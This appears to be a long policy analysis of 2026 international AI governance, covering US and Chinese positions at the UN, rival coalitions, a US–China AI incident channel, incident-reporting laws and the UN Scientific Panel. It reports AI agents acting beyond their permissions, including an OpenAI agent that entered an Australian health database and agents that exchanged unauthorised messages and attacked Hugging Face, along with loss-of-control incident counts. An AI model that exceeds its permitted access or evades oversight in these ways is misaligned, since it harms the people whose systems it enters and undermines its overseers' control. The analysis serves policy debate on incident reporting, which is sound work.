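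It is not a fixed American position, though, since the Assembly's first resolution on AI came from the United States under President Joe Biden.

### The administration's reasons

US officials gave a fuller explanation in June, at a summit in Washington for Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on technology supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports speeches by Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, and Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state.

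Helberg made an argument about innovation, saying that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction. This is a reasonable response to a government that wants to regulate every use of AI in a hospital or bank, but a weaker response to the Call, which concerned only the few most capable models. Helberg spoke before the July incident, but Kratsios spoke after it, and news reports of his statement include no explanation of how companies would prevent another one.

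He also proposed "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as the ability "to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs", in place of the "digital sovereignty" that some governments want. By digital sovereignty he meant building and controlling every layer of their technology at home. Under his proposal, trusted partners would specialise, work together and compete. This would suit a Dutch maker of chip machines but offer little to a country that only buys AI, since its supplier could still cut it off.

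Two of the most capable American models "went dark worldwide" for 18 days in June because of the US government, writes Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. These were the Anthropic models that the government had barred foreigners from using. No international body could have acted so quickly or drastically. The administration evidently has no objection in principle to stopping a frontier model, as long as the US government makes the decision.

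The US government also opposes constraints from its suppliers. According to Tanner and colleagues, a presidential memorandum of 5 June orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Kratsios's complaint about outside constraints in September is consistent with that policy.

Landau was blunter, and wanted to dispel "the myth of AI global governance" in bodies such as the UN and China's proposed AI organisation. He said that American companies, not governments, had built the most advanced AI. The administration had already acted on its distrust of UN bodies in January 2026, when the United States left the World Health Organization. That organization's powers in an epidemic are the closest existing model for the emergency meetings that the Call proposes.

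The last reason is competition with China. Landau told the summit that if the United States frees its private sector and works with like-minded countries, "no state-directed rival can keep pace". Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a critical commentary, argues that once the administration treats American technological primacy as a national security issue, it can describe any slowdown as strategically dangerous.

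The worry behind the American position has some basis. If American companies slowed down alone, Chinese ones would catch up. If both countries signed the same limits, American courts, journalists and employees would probably expose American violations sooner than anybody exposed Chinese ones. This is a reason to want strict verification, and it counts much less against a treaty with good inspectors than against one without any.

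### Pax Silica and the cooperation that Washington accepts

Pax Silica began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and the rare earth metals needed to make electronics. The State Department coordinates it. At the June summit, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union joined, bringing the number of signatories to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

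The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", which supports a pro-growth approach to AI. On the first day of the summit, Landau said it had more than 20 supporters, so either more countries joined later or he was being cautious.

The State Department expects to fund three projects with $1 million to $50 million each. It plans a digital platform that would confirm where chips and critical minerals come from and speed them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. The platform's purpose is commercial, but reliable records of where advanced chips go would also help anyone who wanted to verify limits on AI, so the Trump administration may end up paying for part of a system that it doesn't want the UN to run.

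None of this deals with loss of control, for which the administration relies on voluntary arrangements with American developers. Trump's executive order of 2 June lets officials designate "covered frontier models" in a classified process and invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. It explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't mention testing and specifies no use for the 30 days other than deciding whether a model is covered.

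A separate government office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does test models before release. It has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, a group that includes most of the leading American developers. It was unclear in August whether the new access scheme would contribute to this testing or run separately. Both arrangements centre on a model's release, so neither would necessarily have caught the research model behind the July incident.

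The United States also accepts direct talks with China. During Xi's state visit that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, which they can do without a secretariat, a vote or the involvement of other countries.

### The UN role that China supports

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Council on 23 September that the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance and that developing countries should have more say in it. He called for a global framework with broad consensus to be set up soon, according to 尚 and 谭. He also said countries should coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards.

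China has held this position for several years. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. At the Council's 2025 meeting, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that countries urgently needed a consensus on governance (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). In May 2026, Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, told a group of countries that governance must keep pace with the technology (*Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026). The group works on AI capacity-building, meaning the skills and equipment that poorer countries need to use AI. This suggests that China sees governance partly as a way to help those countries use the technology.

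Much of Fu's September statement was about access. He said every country has the right to choose AI technology, products and services according to its own needs and the market. He criticised exclusive "small circles" that force others to take sides, and warned that they would split technical standards and leave systems unable to work together. He didn't name Pax Silica, but it seems the most likely target. He also accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

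This position helps China diplomatically. Malaysia, South Africa and Brazil made similar complaints in the general debate, and a Chinese ambassador can gain goodwill by repeating them in the Council while giving up little. The position also helps Chinese businesses, because the right to choose any supplier includes the right to choose a Chinese one. The "technological barriers" that Fu condemned again in November would include American controls on chip exports to China.

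尚 and 谭 report that Fu asked states to improve regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with risks from AI itself and from its use. He wanted firm action against terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs that misuse it. He called for caution on military AI, opposed an arms race, and said humans should always keep the final decision. He also pressed for technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight, which goes further than anything Kratsios offered.

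Fu encouraged open-source AI, and Chinese companies are its leading suppliers. This works against another part of his statement, because the terrorists and criminals he wants to stop can also get open models and remove their safeguards. For most current models, wider access may justify that risk. The risk would be too great for a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen, and Fu didn't say which models he would consider too dangerous to release openly.

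Xi took a softer tone at the White House on 24 September. He said the two countries shared a "responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" (Ruberry, 2026, *Xi calls for ‘healthy’ competition between China and US*). He also urged them to keep AI under "human control" and to communicate better (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Trump hails 'great friendship'*). The leaders who signed the Call that Monday would have agreed with nearly all of this.

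However, the reports of Fu's and Xi's remarks do not mention the independent evaluation or verification that the Call requested. They also do not mention a capability threshold at which states would have to consult each other, or a requirement that developers show a model is safe before training or releasing it. *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera article, reports that both presidents rebuffed American technology companies' calls to slow development.

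### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also started an organisation of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit later that year, where the United States skipped the leaders' meetings. At the 2026 conference, held from 17 to 20 July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters are to be in Shanghai.

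The signatories are about 15% of the UN's members, and the United States isn't one of them. Governments usually have to ratify such an agreement after signing it, so there may be fewer full members than signatories for some time. Fu told the Council that China welcomed more countries and that this was the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. The claim to be first is fair if it means a separate organisation with its own founding treaty. The Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France helped start in 2020, was a looser initiative that later merged its work with that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

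The organisation's tasks are still rather vague. When China proposed it, officials spoke of joint innovation, help for developing countries, and coordination of rules and technical standards. Tanner and colleagues describe it as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation. At the same conference in July, China's economic planning agency released an action plan covering eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. The plan may indicate what members will work on first. The organisation's stated aims do not include inspecting AI laboratories.

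Chinese officials present it as support for the UN. Their argument has some merit, because the UN has little money for AI and many governments want practical help more than further debate. In consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. An organisation that trained engineers in Lusaka or gave researchers there time on Chinese computers would provide help that the UN mostly can't.

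Tanner and colleagues are more critical and see an ambition to build an alternative institutional structure. There would be a direct conflict if the organisation began to set standards. China has one vote in 193 in the Assembly, but it would have much more influence in an organisation that it proposed, hosts and will probably help to pay for. Members that adopted Chinese tests and technical formats would also find it easier to keep buying Chinese systems.

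The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is a useful precedent. China proposed it in 2013, based it in Beijing and kept about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions. The United States objected, but Britain, France and Germany joined anyway. American critics had expected the bank to undermine the World Bank, but it ended up complementing it, and the two have financed many projects together. However, the bank had a large membership, published voting shares and billions of dollars in capital, while the AI organisation has 29 signatories and a much less definite job.

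Whether the Shanghai organization complements or competes with the UN will depend on choices China can still make. China could share test results with the Scientific Panel and bring its standards to bodies that everyone can join. If it offers computing power only to members and promotes its own standards, Fu's complaint about small circles will apply to the Shanghai organization too.

### Whether either country would accept inspection

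We can't infer from China's support for the UN whether it would open its laboratories to foreigners. Nobody has made a request to do so that China has to answer. As long as the United States opposes any new global structure, China can support one in general terms with little risk of being bound by it.

Chinese law already requires companies to register many public AI services and have them assessed before launch, so Chinese developers are used to official checks. But their own government runs these checks, and the 2023 rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, the type that caused the trouble at OpenAI in July. When Fu asks companies to accept "public" oversight, he may mean only oversight by their own governments.

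Western governments started both the Call and the Paris Call, so China's absence from them doesn't prove much. Fu also told the Council in November that states must not use a technological advantage to interfere in others' internal affairs. A government that wanted to keep inspectors out could easily make the same argument.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives more reason for hope. China and the United States both ratified it in 1997, and both let international inspectors into commercial chemical plants that could be misused to make weapons. Each therefore accepted foreign inspection of private industry under a treaty that applied the same rules to everyone and protected business secrets. But Congress let the president refuse an inspection that threatened national security, and the Senate insisted that samples stay in the country. Both governments would surely want at least as much protection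 for AI, because a stolen model is worth far more than a chemical sample.

The US administration has repeatedly objected to centralised control and global governance of AI, but it has no general objection to common technical standards. CAISI tests models with developers' consent, and the United States belongs to an international network in which government institutes compare their testing methods. A shared test of whether a model can break into a company's computer network would fit this approach, as long as no UN body could force anyone to use it.

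Verification is a harder case, but Trump has proposed a form of it. In his 2025 speech to the Assembly, he said the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust, and he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. Although this plan would use AI to check on weapons rather than let inspectors check on AI, it is hard to reconcile with a blanket refusal of international verification.

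Two governments can also inspect each other without an international organisation. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the gates of a missile factory in each country. A similar agreement between the United States and China would meet Landau's objection to the UN. It would leave out all other countries, including those whose computers the agents might attack. The two governments have also never had an arms treaty of this kind with each other. Even so, such an agreement seems easier to imagine than a UN inspectorate that both would accept.

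The United States would probably reject the Call's proposed institution in its current form, because the White House would see it as a step towards a central authority. Supporters of the institution might do better to offer common testing standards separately, through the network the United States already belongs to.

### How isolated the United States was

Gold wrote on 25 September that the White House and its allies were "lonely" in insisting that American AI must accelerate without ground rules from governments, and that even Xi offered a contrast. Three days later The Irish Times contrasted the American position with that of much of the world. Liberia, which has close historical ties to the United States, was among the countries that disagreed with the American position in the Council. Its ambassador, Lewis Brown, said any technology that affects war and sovereignty is "squarely within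 the purview of the Council", but warned against both too much regulation and too little.

The number of countries that have signed something gives a different picture.

| Initiative | Led by | Signatories | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica declaration | United States | 24, including the EU (June 2026) | Secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths |
| AI Opportunity Partnership statement | United States | 35 countries (June 2026) | A pro-growth approach to AI |
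| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | 29 countries (July 2026) | Cooperation on innovation, development and rules |
| The Call | Norway and Finland | 20 countries and the European Commission (21 September); 32 countries and the Commission (20 November) | Human control of frontier AI |

By this measure, the American statement has more supporters than either the Chinese organisation or the Call. But countries that favour growth don't necessarily oppose global rules. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Call in September. The EU also joined Pax Silica, and the president of its Commission signed the Call. They seem to want both American chips and international controls. Very few countries share Washington's view that there should be no global governance, though many are its partners in AI trade. Among the Council's other permanent members, Russia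 perhaps came closest to supporting that view when it demanded national control and consensus.

These partnerships may still help the United States at the UN. Greece and Panama both joined Pax Silica in June, and both are elected members of the Security Council, where a resolution on frontier AI might need their votes. They would have to weigh the trouble that voting against the United States might cause them.

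The United States was not alone in refusing to slow AI development. Xi also refused, Singapore's foreign minister thought it was too late to ask for a pause, and France still planned to join the race.

The administration argues that it offers other countries something better than rules. Kratsios promised allies a share of the benefits, and Landau argued that free-market partners would outperform everyone else. If most of the computing power is American, losing an argument in New York probably does the United States little harm for now, because its critics will keep buying. But this defence depends on American supply being reliable, and the 18 days in June gave customers a good reason to look for another supplier. China's ambassador, speaking in the same room, offered them open models that nobody can switch off.

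### The American shift from September to November

Trump's tone on AI changed within three weeks. On 14 September he dismissed the fear that AI could destroy humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 4 October, less than two weeks after his speech to the Assembly, he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

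The choice of an intelligence chief fits the June order, which had already given the lead on frontier models to the Treasury and two security agencies and left the government's standards institute with a consulting role. Intelligence officials are well placed to notice a foreign attack or a stolen model, but they are less used to publishing what they find. Other countries would need those findings published to learn from American incidents.

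In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). That condition would allow rules that put little burden on American companies, and stricter ones if China verifiably followed them too. It would rule out the unilateral slowdown that some of the companies' employees had asked for.

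Then on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two November remarks are compatible if "guardrails" means light or voluntary measures like those the government already had. A company could read them that way and change nothing. Trump had gone from denying the danger to saying that somebody should manage it, a real change in a president who shapes his party's views. But he had not proposed any binding rule, at home or abroad, or withdrawn Kratsios's objection to global governance.

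China's position barely changed. Five days after Trump's remark to foreign leaders, Fu told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology and that countries should not overstretch the idea of national security, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He said China was ready to work with all parties on a fair system, but he still didn't say whether that system could send inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

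## How states would report AI incidents to one another

Governments and companies that agreed on little else supported reporting AI incidents. The leaders who signed the Call wanted it, all four people who briefed the Security Council asked for some form of it, and the United States and China announced a channel for it on 25 September. The Center on International Cooperation describes the US–China deal as "narrow" and places it alongside the coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's own processes.

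A promise to report AI incidents is easy to make because it doesn't slow companies down or let foreign inspectors into their laboratories. The difficulties start when governments have to settle which events count, how fast they must report them and who may read the reports.

### The channel between the United States and China

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September, and that the talks left out US controls on chip exports. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

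China presented the AI exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). That helps explain why Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng handled the subject, although neither would normally be the first official to hear about a runaway AI agent.

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later, the White House announced a channel for the US and China to report AI incidents in a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its own version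 on Saturday.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the agreement. The two governments set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American version refers to "super intelligence", while the Chinese version refers to AI. The next exchange is due by November 2026 in the American version and in November in the Chinese one.

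Neither government appears to have published a longer text. The published sentences commit both sides to creating a channel but don't require either to report anything through it. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

On 28 September a foreign journalist asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, whether such a limited mechanism meant that China was moving towards the American view of AI governance. Guo answered that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, but that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). China can hold both positions because two governments can warn each other without reducing the UN's role.

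Bessent described the channel more fully in a speech on 10 November. It would let either government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the channel was still only planned. A week later, public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

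Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks, and Trump named superintelligence as an area for cooperation. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention the incident channel. It is unclear whether the promised dialogue took place that month. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). That would be their next chance to discuss the channel.

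Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which let the two governments reach each other but obliged neither to use it. China and the United States have had trouble with such links. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

In the title of their article, Kelly and colleagues call for "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. On that view, the dialogue may be more useful than the channel. Officials who have already discussed what counts as a serious incident are more likely to believe an alert and answer it.

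The other proposals would reach more countries but are no more detailed. The Call, as published by the President of Finland, doesn't define the "serious safety incidents" that governments should report, and states have not agreed on the common definition that Bengio wanted. According to Xinhua, Altman wanted incidents to be classified as well as reported, and wanted secure channels that would include governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts. Amodei's notification system would cover incidents significant to global security. These ideas are compatible, but they don't specify whether a company should report to its own government, to the victim or to an international body.

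### The Australian health portal

An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health statistics database without permission. iTnews, which also published *AI leaders warn UN of security risks* (2026), called the database a Medicare data portal in a headline. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.

The intrusion took place in June, and Prime Minister Albanese disclosed it publicly on 23 September, at least twelve weeks later. It is less clear when OpenAI noticed the intrusion, whether the Australian government found it independently or heard of it from the company, and how long Albanese had known.

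OpenAI's own record doesn't settle when it learned of the Australian access. It could have been within days, during the company's investigation in late July, or later. OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its models until 20 July, and the outside analysis of that attack did not cover June. If OpenAI knew in June and kept quiet for weeks, it failed to report the access, but if it found out only in September, its monitoring failed and a duty to report would have helped much less.

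Albanese had signed the Call two days before his disclosure. His statement to reporters was in effect an incident report that the victim gave to everyone at once, with little detail. Most other governments probably learned about the case the same way.

Australian privacy law puts the duty to report a data breach on the organisation that holds the data. An agency that suspects a serious breach of personal information has 30 days to assess it. If the breach is likely to cause serious harm, the agency must notify the regulator and the people affected. The law does not require a foreign developer to report that its AI agent caused the breach.

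### Existing duties in California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act both require developers to report incidents. A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines to the Act's general duty.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which regulators presume above 10²⁵ operations |
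| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Act requires reports "without undue delay". The code allows 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
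| Later reports | The state publishes anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Companies send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 would probably not have covered the Australian case. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, which for an autonomous cyberattack means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It may not apply here, because an agent can enter a foreign database without deceiving anyone at OpenAI.

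The code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits better. But the AI Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, and OpenAI could argue that an unreleased research model falls outside it. The Commission also could not fine model providers under the Act until 2 August 2026, after the intrusion.

If both laws had applied and OpenAI had discovered the access on 30 June, the EU report would have been due on 5 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and the Californian report on 15 July. If OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July, the reports would have been due on 25 July and 4 August. All four deadlines fall well before Albanese's press conference. However, the reports would have gone to EU and Californian authorities, and neither law requires anyone to inform the Australian government.

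### From detection to follow-up

A scheme between states would have to add that missing link, and it would first need to define an incident. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, cites two counts that cover different periods and different kinds of event. Stanford's AI Index found 362 AI safety incidents in 2025, while CLTR, a British research centre, had recorded 1,664 loss-of-control incidents by August 2026, including 306 in July. At July's rate, reporting every case on CLTR's list would produce about ten alerts a day, and officials would soon stop reading them.

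For a warning system, defining incidents by unauthorised action is better than defining them by harm. A definition based on harm would lead to fewer reports, but governments would hear about a dangerous agent only after it had done damage. A definition based on unauthorised action would have covered the Australian incident as soon as the agent entered the portal, whatever it found there.

Either the developer or the victim may detect an incident first. A developer can use its logs to trace what an agent did, while a victim may see only an intruder. Hugging Face went to law enforcement in July without knowing who had attacked it. A reporting scheme should therefore accept reports from both victims and developers, and compare them. California's SB 53 already lets members of the public report incidents to the state. If an Australian agency and Hugging Face had each described its intruder to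 the same office, staff there might have noticed a resemblance before OpenAI did.

Civil aviation has workable rules for who notifies whom. When an airliner crashes abroad, the country where it happened notifies the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft. Under similar rules, Australia would notify the United States if it found the intrusion first, and the US government would ask OpenAI for its records. If OpenAI found it first, it would tell the US government, which would tell Australia. It would be faster for a company to warn the victim directly, but the company would need to know which office to call. Each country would need a contact point reachable at any hour, as countries already have for disease outbreaks.

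The deadline should allow for mistakes, since early reports of the Hugging Face attack greatly undercounted the agents. If governments had to wait for an accurate number, the warning would arrive too late to be useful. A brief notice within 24 hours, followed by a fuller report within weeks, would work better, as long as companies could correct the notice without penalty.

Altman's request for classification raises the question of how to grade severity. Nuclear regulators use a scale from 0 to 7, on which Chernobyl and Fukushima both rank 7. Japan first rated Fukushima at 4 and took a month to raise it to 7, so an early grade can be badly wrong. The Australian case would rank low if the agent had seen only published totals, higher if it had reached patients' records, and higher again if it was still active or had done the same elsewhere. On the first day, perhaps nobody would know which of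 these was true. The grade would determine how widely the alert was sent, and when in doubt officials should start high and lower it later.

A useful report explains how the agent got in, but until the owner repairs the weakness, another attacker could use that explanation to get in the same way. Altman's secure channels would help among governments that trust each other, but the United States and China have little trust in each other. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required technology suppliers to report software flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and Western security researchers suspect that some of those flaws reach state hackers. An American company would therefore not want to share details of unrepaired weaknesses with China.

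China also has secrets to protect. EconoTimes reports that its ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. Under such controls, a Chinese developer might need a licence before giving foreigners technical details of an incident. A first notice could leave out the method and give only the kind of system affected, the time, and signs others could use to recognise the same agent. Those details would have been enough for other health agencies to check their own logs.

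Follow-up is the step most likely to be neglected after news coverage fades. Under the aviation rules, accident investigators look for causes rather than blame and produce a preliminary report within 30 days. The countries involved can send representatives. Applied to the Australian portal, these rules would let investigators from Canberra examine OpenAI's relevant logs for any period they considered important, not only one OpenAI had chosen.

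With a reporting duty in place, Australia could have learned earlier what had happened, and other governments could have had a reason to search their own systems, though the duty would not have kept the agent out of the portal. The OpenAI team that saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages in May might also have had a stronger reason to insist that its superiors act. Hugging Face would have benefited only if somebody had discovered the June intrusion by early July and passed the warning on.

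### Where reporting between states would break down

A government can't report an incident that only a company knows about. The Trump administration relies largely on voluntary arrangements with developers, so the US government may have nothing to report. California may forward its reports to the federal government, but a warning that took 15 days to reach Sacramento and then went through Washington to Beijing would be of little use in an emergency. China requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, so its government might learn of a comparable domestic incident much sooner, but it could still decide not to disclose it.

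Companies have a good reason to keep quiet about incidents, because a prompt report can become evidence in a lawsuit. American aviation has partly solved this problem by letting pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a NASA-run programme within ten days usually avoid a penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. AI companies might report more under similar protection, but Australia would probably not accept OpenAI escaping responsibility for an intrusion by reporting it. A better arrangement would keep the report out of court but leave the company liable for the harm, which the victim would have to prove from other evidence.

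Military systems are harder still. According to Huxiu, CNN reported on 18 September that an AI chatbot used by US special operations intelligence had wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst rejected the report. The Pentagon declined to comment. Huxiu's commentator sees this as the direct cause of the talks two days later, but the dates alone don't prove it, and neither government has linked the two.

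If the account is right, this is the kind of misunderstanding that a US–China channel ought to prevent, yet most definitions of an AI incident would exclude it. The chatbot stayed within its permitted limits, and it caused no harm because a person caught the mistake. A military would also be reluctant to tell a rival how it uses AI to choose targets. After Chernobyl, governments agreed on a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents but makes reporting voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons. All five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those too. States could make a similar voluntary promise for AI, though it would be hard to check.

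Mistrust affects even civilian cases. Lim and Kok mention American accusations of AI theft among the strains on the US-China relationship, and either government might suspect that an alert was incomplete or meant to mislead. But both have a selfish reason to send alerts. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick admission would be embarrassing, but less dangerous than letting Beijing go on believing that.

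The two governments still have to agree on what triggers an alert. According to Huxiu, they have not settled who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, or whether one side may set the threshold alone. China reportedly insists on equal terms. If each government used its own threshold, both would be tempted to set a high one for their own companies and demand a low one from the other.

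A short list of reportable events would be easier to negotiate than a general definition. The first item could be an AI agent entering a computer system in another country without permission. The Australian portal incident would qualify as soon as anyone knew about it, but the attack on Hugging Face would not, because the intruder and the victim were both American.

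## The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI

The UN's two AI bodies serve all 193 member states, unlike the planned channel between the United States and China, which would serve only those two governments. The Scientific Panel gives member states evidence about AI, and they meet at the Global Dialogue to discuss it. Neither body can require a government or company to do anything, so supporters of the Call can use them only to work toward decisions made elsewhere.

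### From the 2023 advisory body to the 2025 resolution

Secretary-General Guterres convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. In September 2024 its experts proposed a scientific panel modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). They also wanted a regular policy dialogue. Camelli and de Mooij's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a paper for the Center on International Cooperation, traces the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue to that advice.

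Governments accepted the panel almost at once because it was already in the draft of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. They adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. Talks on the details, led by Costa Rica and Spain, took another eleven months. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August 2025, sets out the rules.

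The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, though any member could have requested one. The United States did request a vote less than six months later, when the Panel's members came up for appointment.

The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI. The Panel could not, for example, study the US military chatbot that reportedly misidentified a Chinese cargo ship in September.

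### Members, mandate and money

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General publishes an open call for candidates, weighs their expertise along with regional and gender balance, and recommends a list of 40 for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates and members must disclose conflicts of interest. Company employees are eligible, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft is a member.

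One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

The Panel writes one summary report a year, and thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. Both must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel can find that safeguards lag behind capabilities and describe how aviation regulators handle incidents, but it can't tell governments to license AI developers. The co-chairs seem content with this limit. According to Tanner and colleagues, they argued in July that recommendations would politicise the Panel's evidence.

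The Panel is modelled on the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, but governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, whereas the Panel's findings need no approval from the UN or its member states. This lets the Panel publish quickly and makes it harder for a government to weaken the wording. However, a government can't easily disown a statement about global warming that it has approved, and no government has approved any of the Panel's findings.

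The Panel gets no new money from the UN's regular budget. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Global Dialogue within existing resources, and invited states, foundations and companies to contribute voluntarily. The resolution requires donations to be public, its only stated protection against donors' influence. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, coordinates a secretariat that includes people from the UN's telecommunication and cultural agencies.

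On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 members of the Panel by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The US delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

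Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. China wanted the Panel to make capacity-building a core issue. Britain asked the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

### What the Panel had found by the high-level week

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its appointment. It warned that AI was developing faster than scientific understanding and policy, and that there was no guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026). The Panel also said that governments need evidence to act, but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear.

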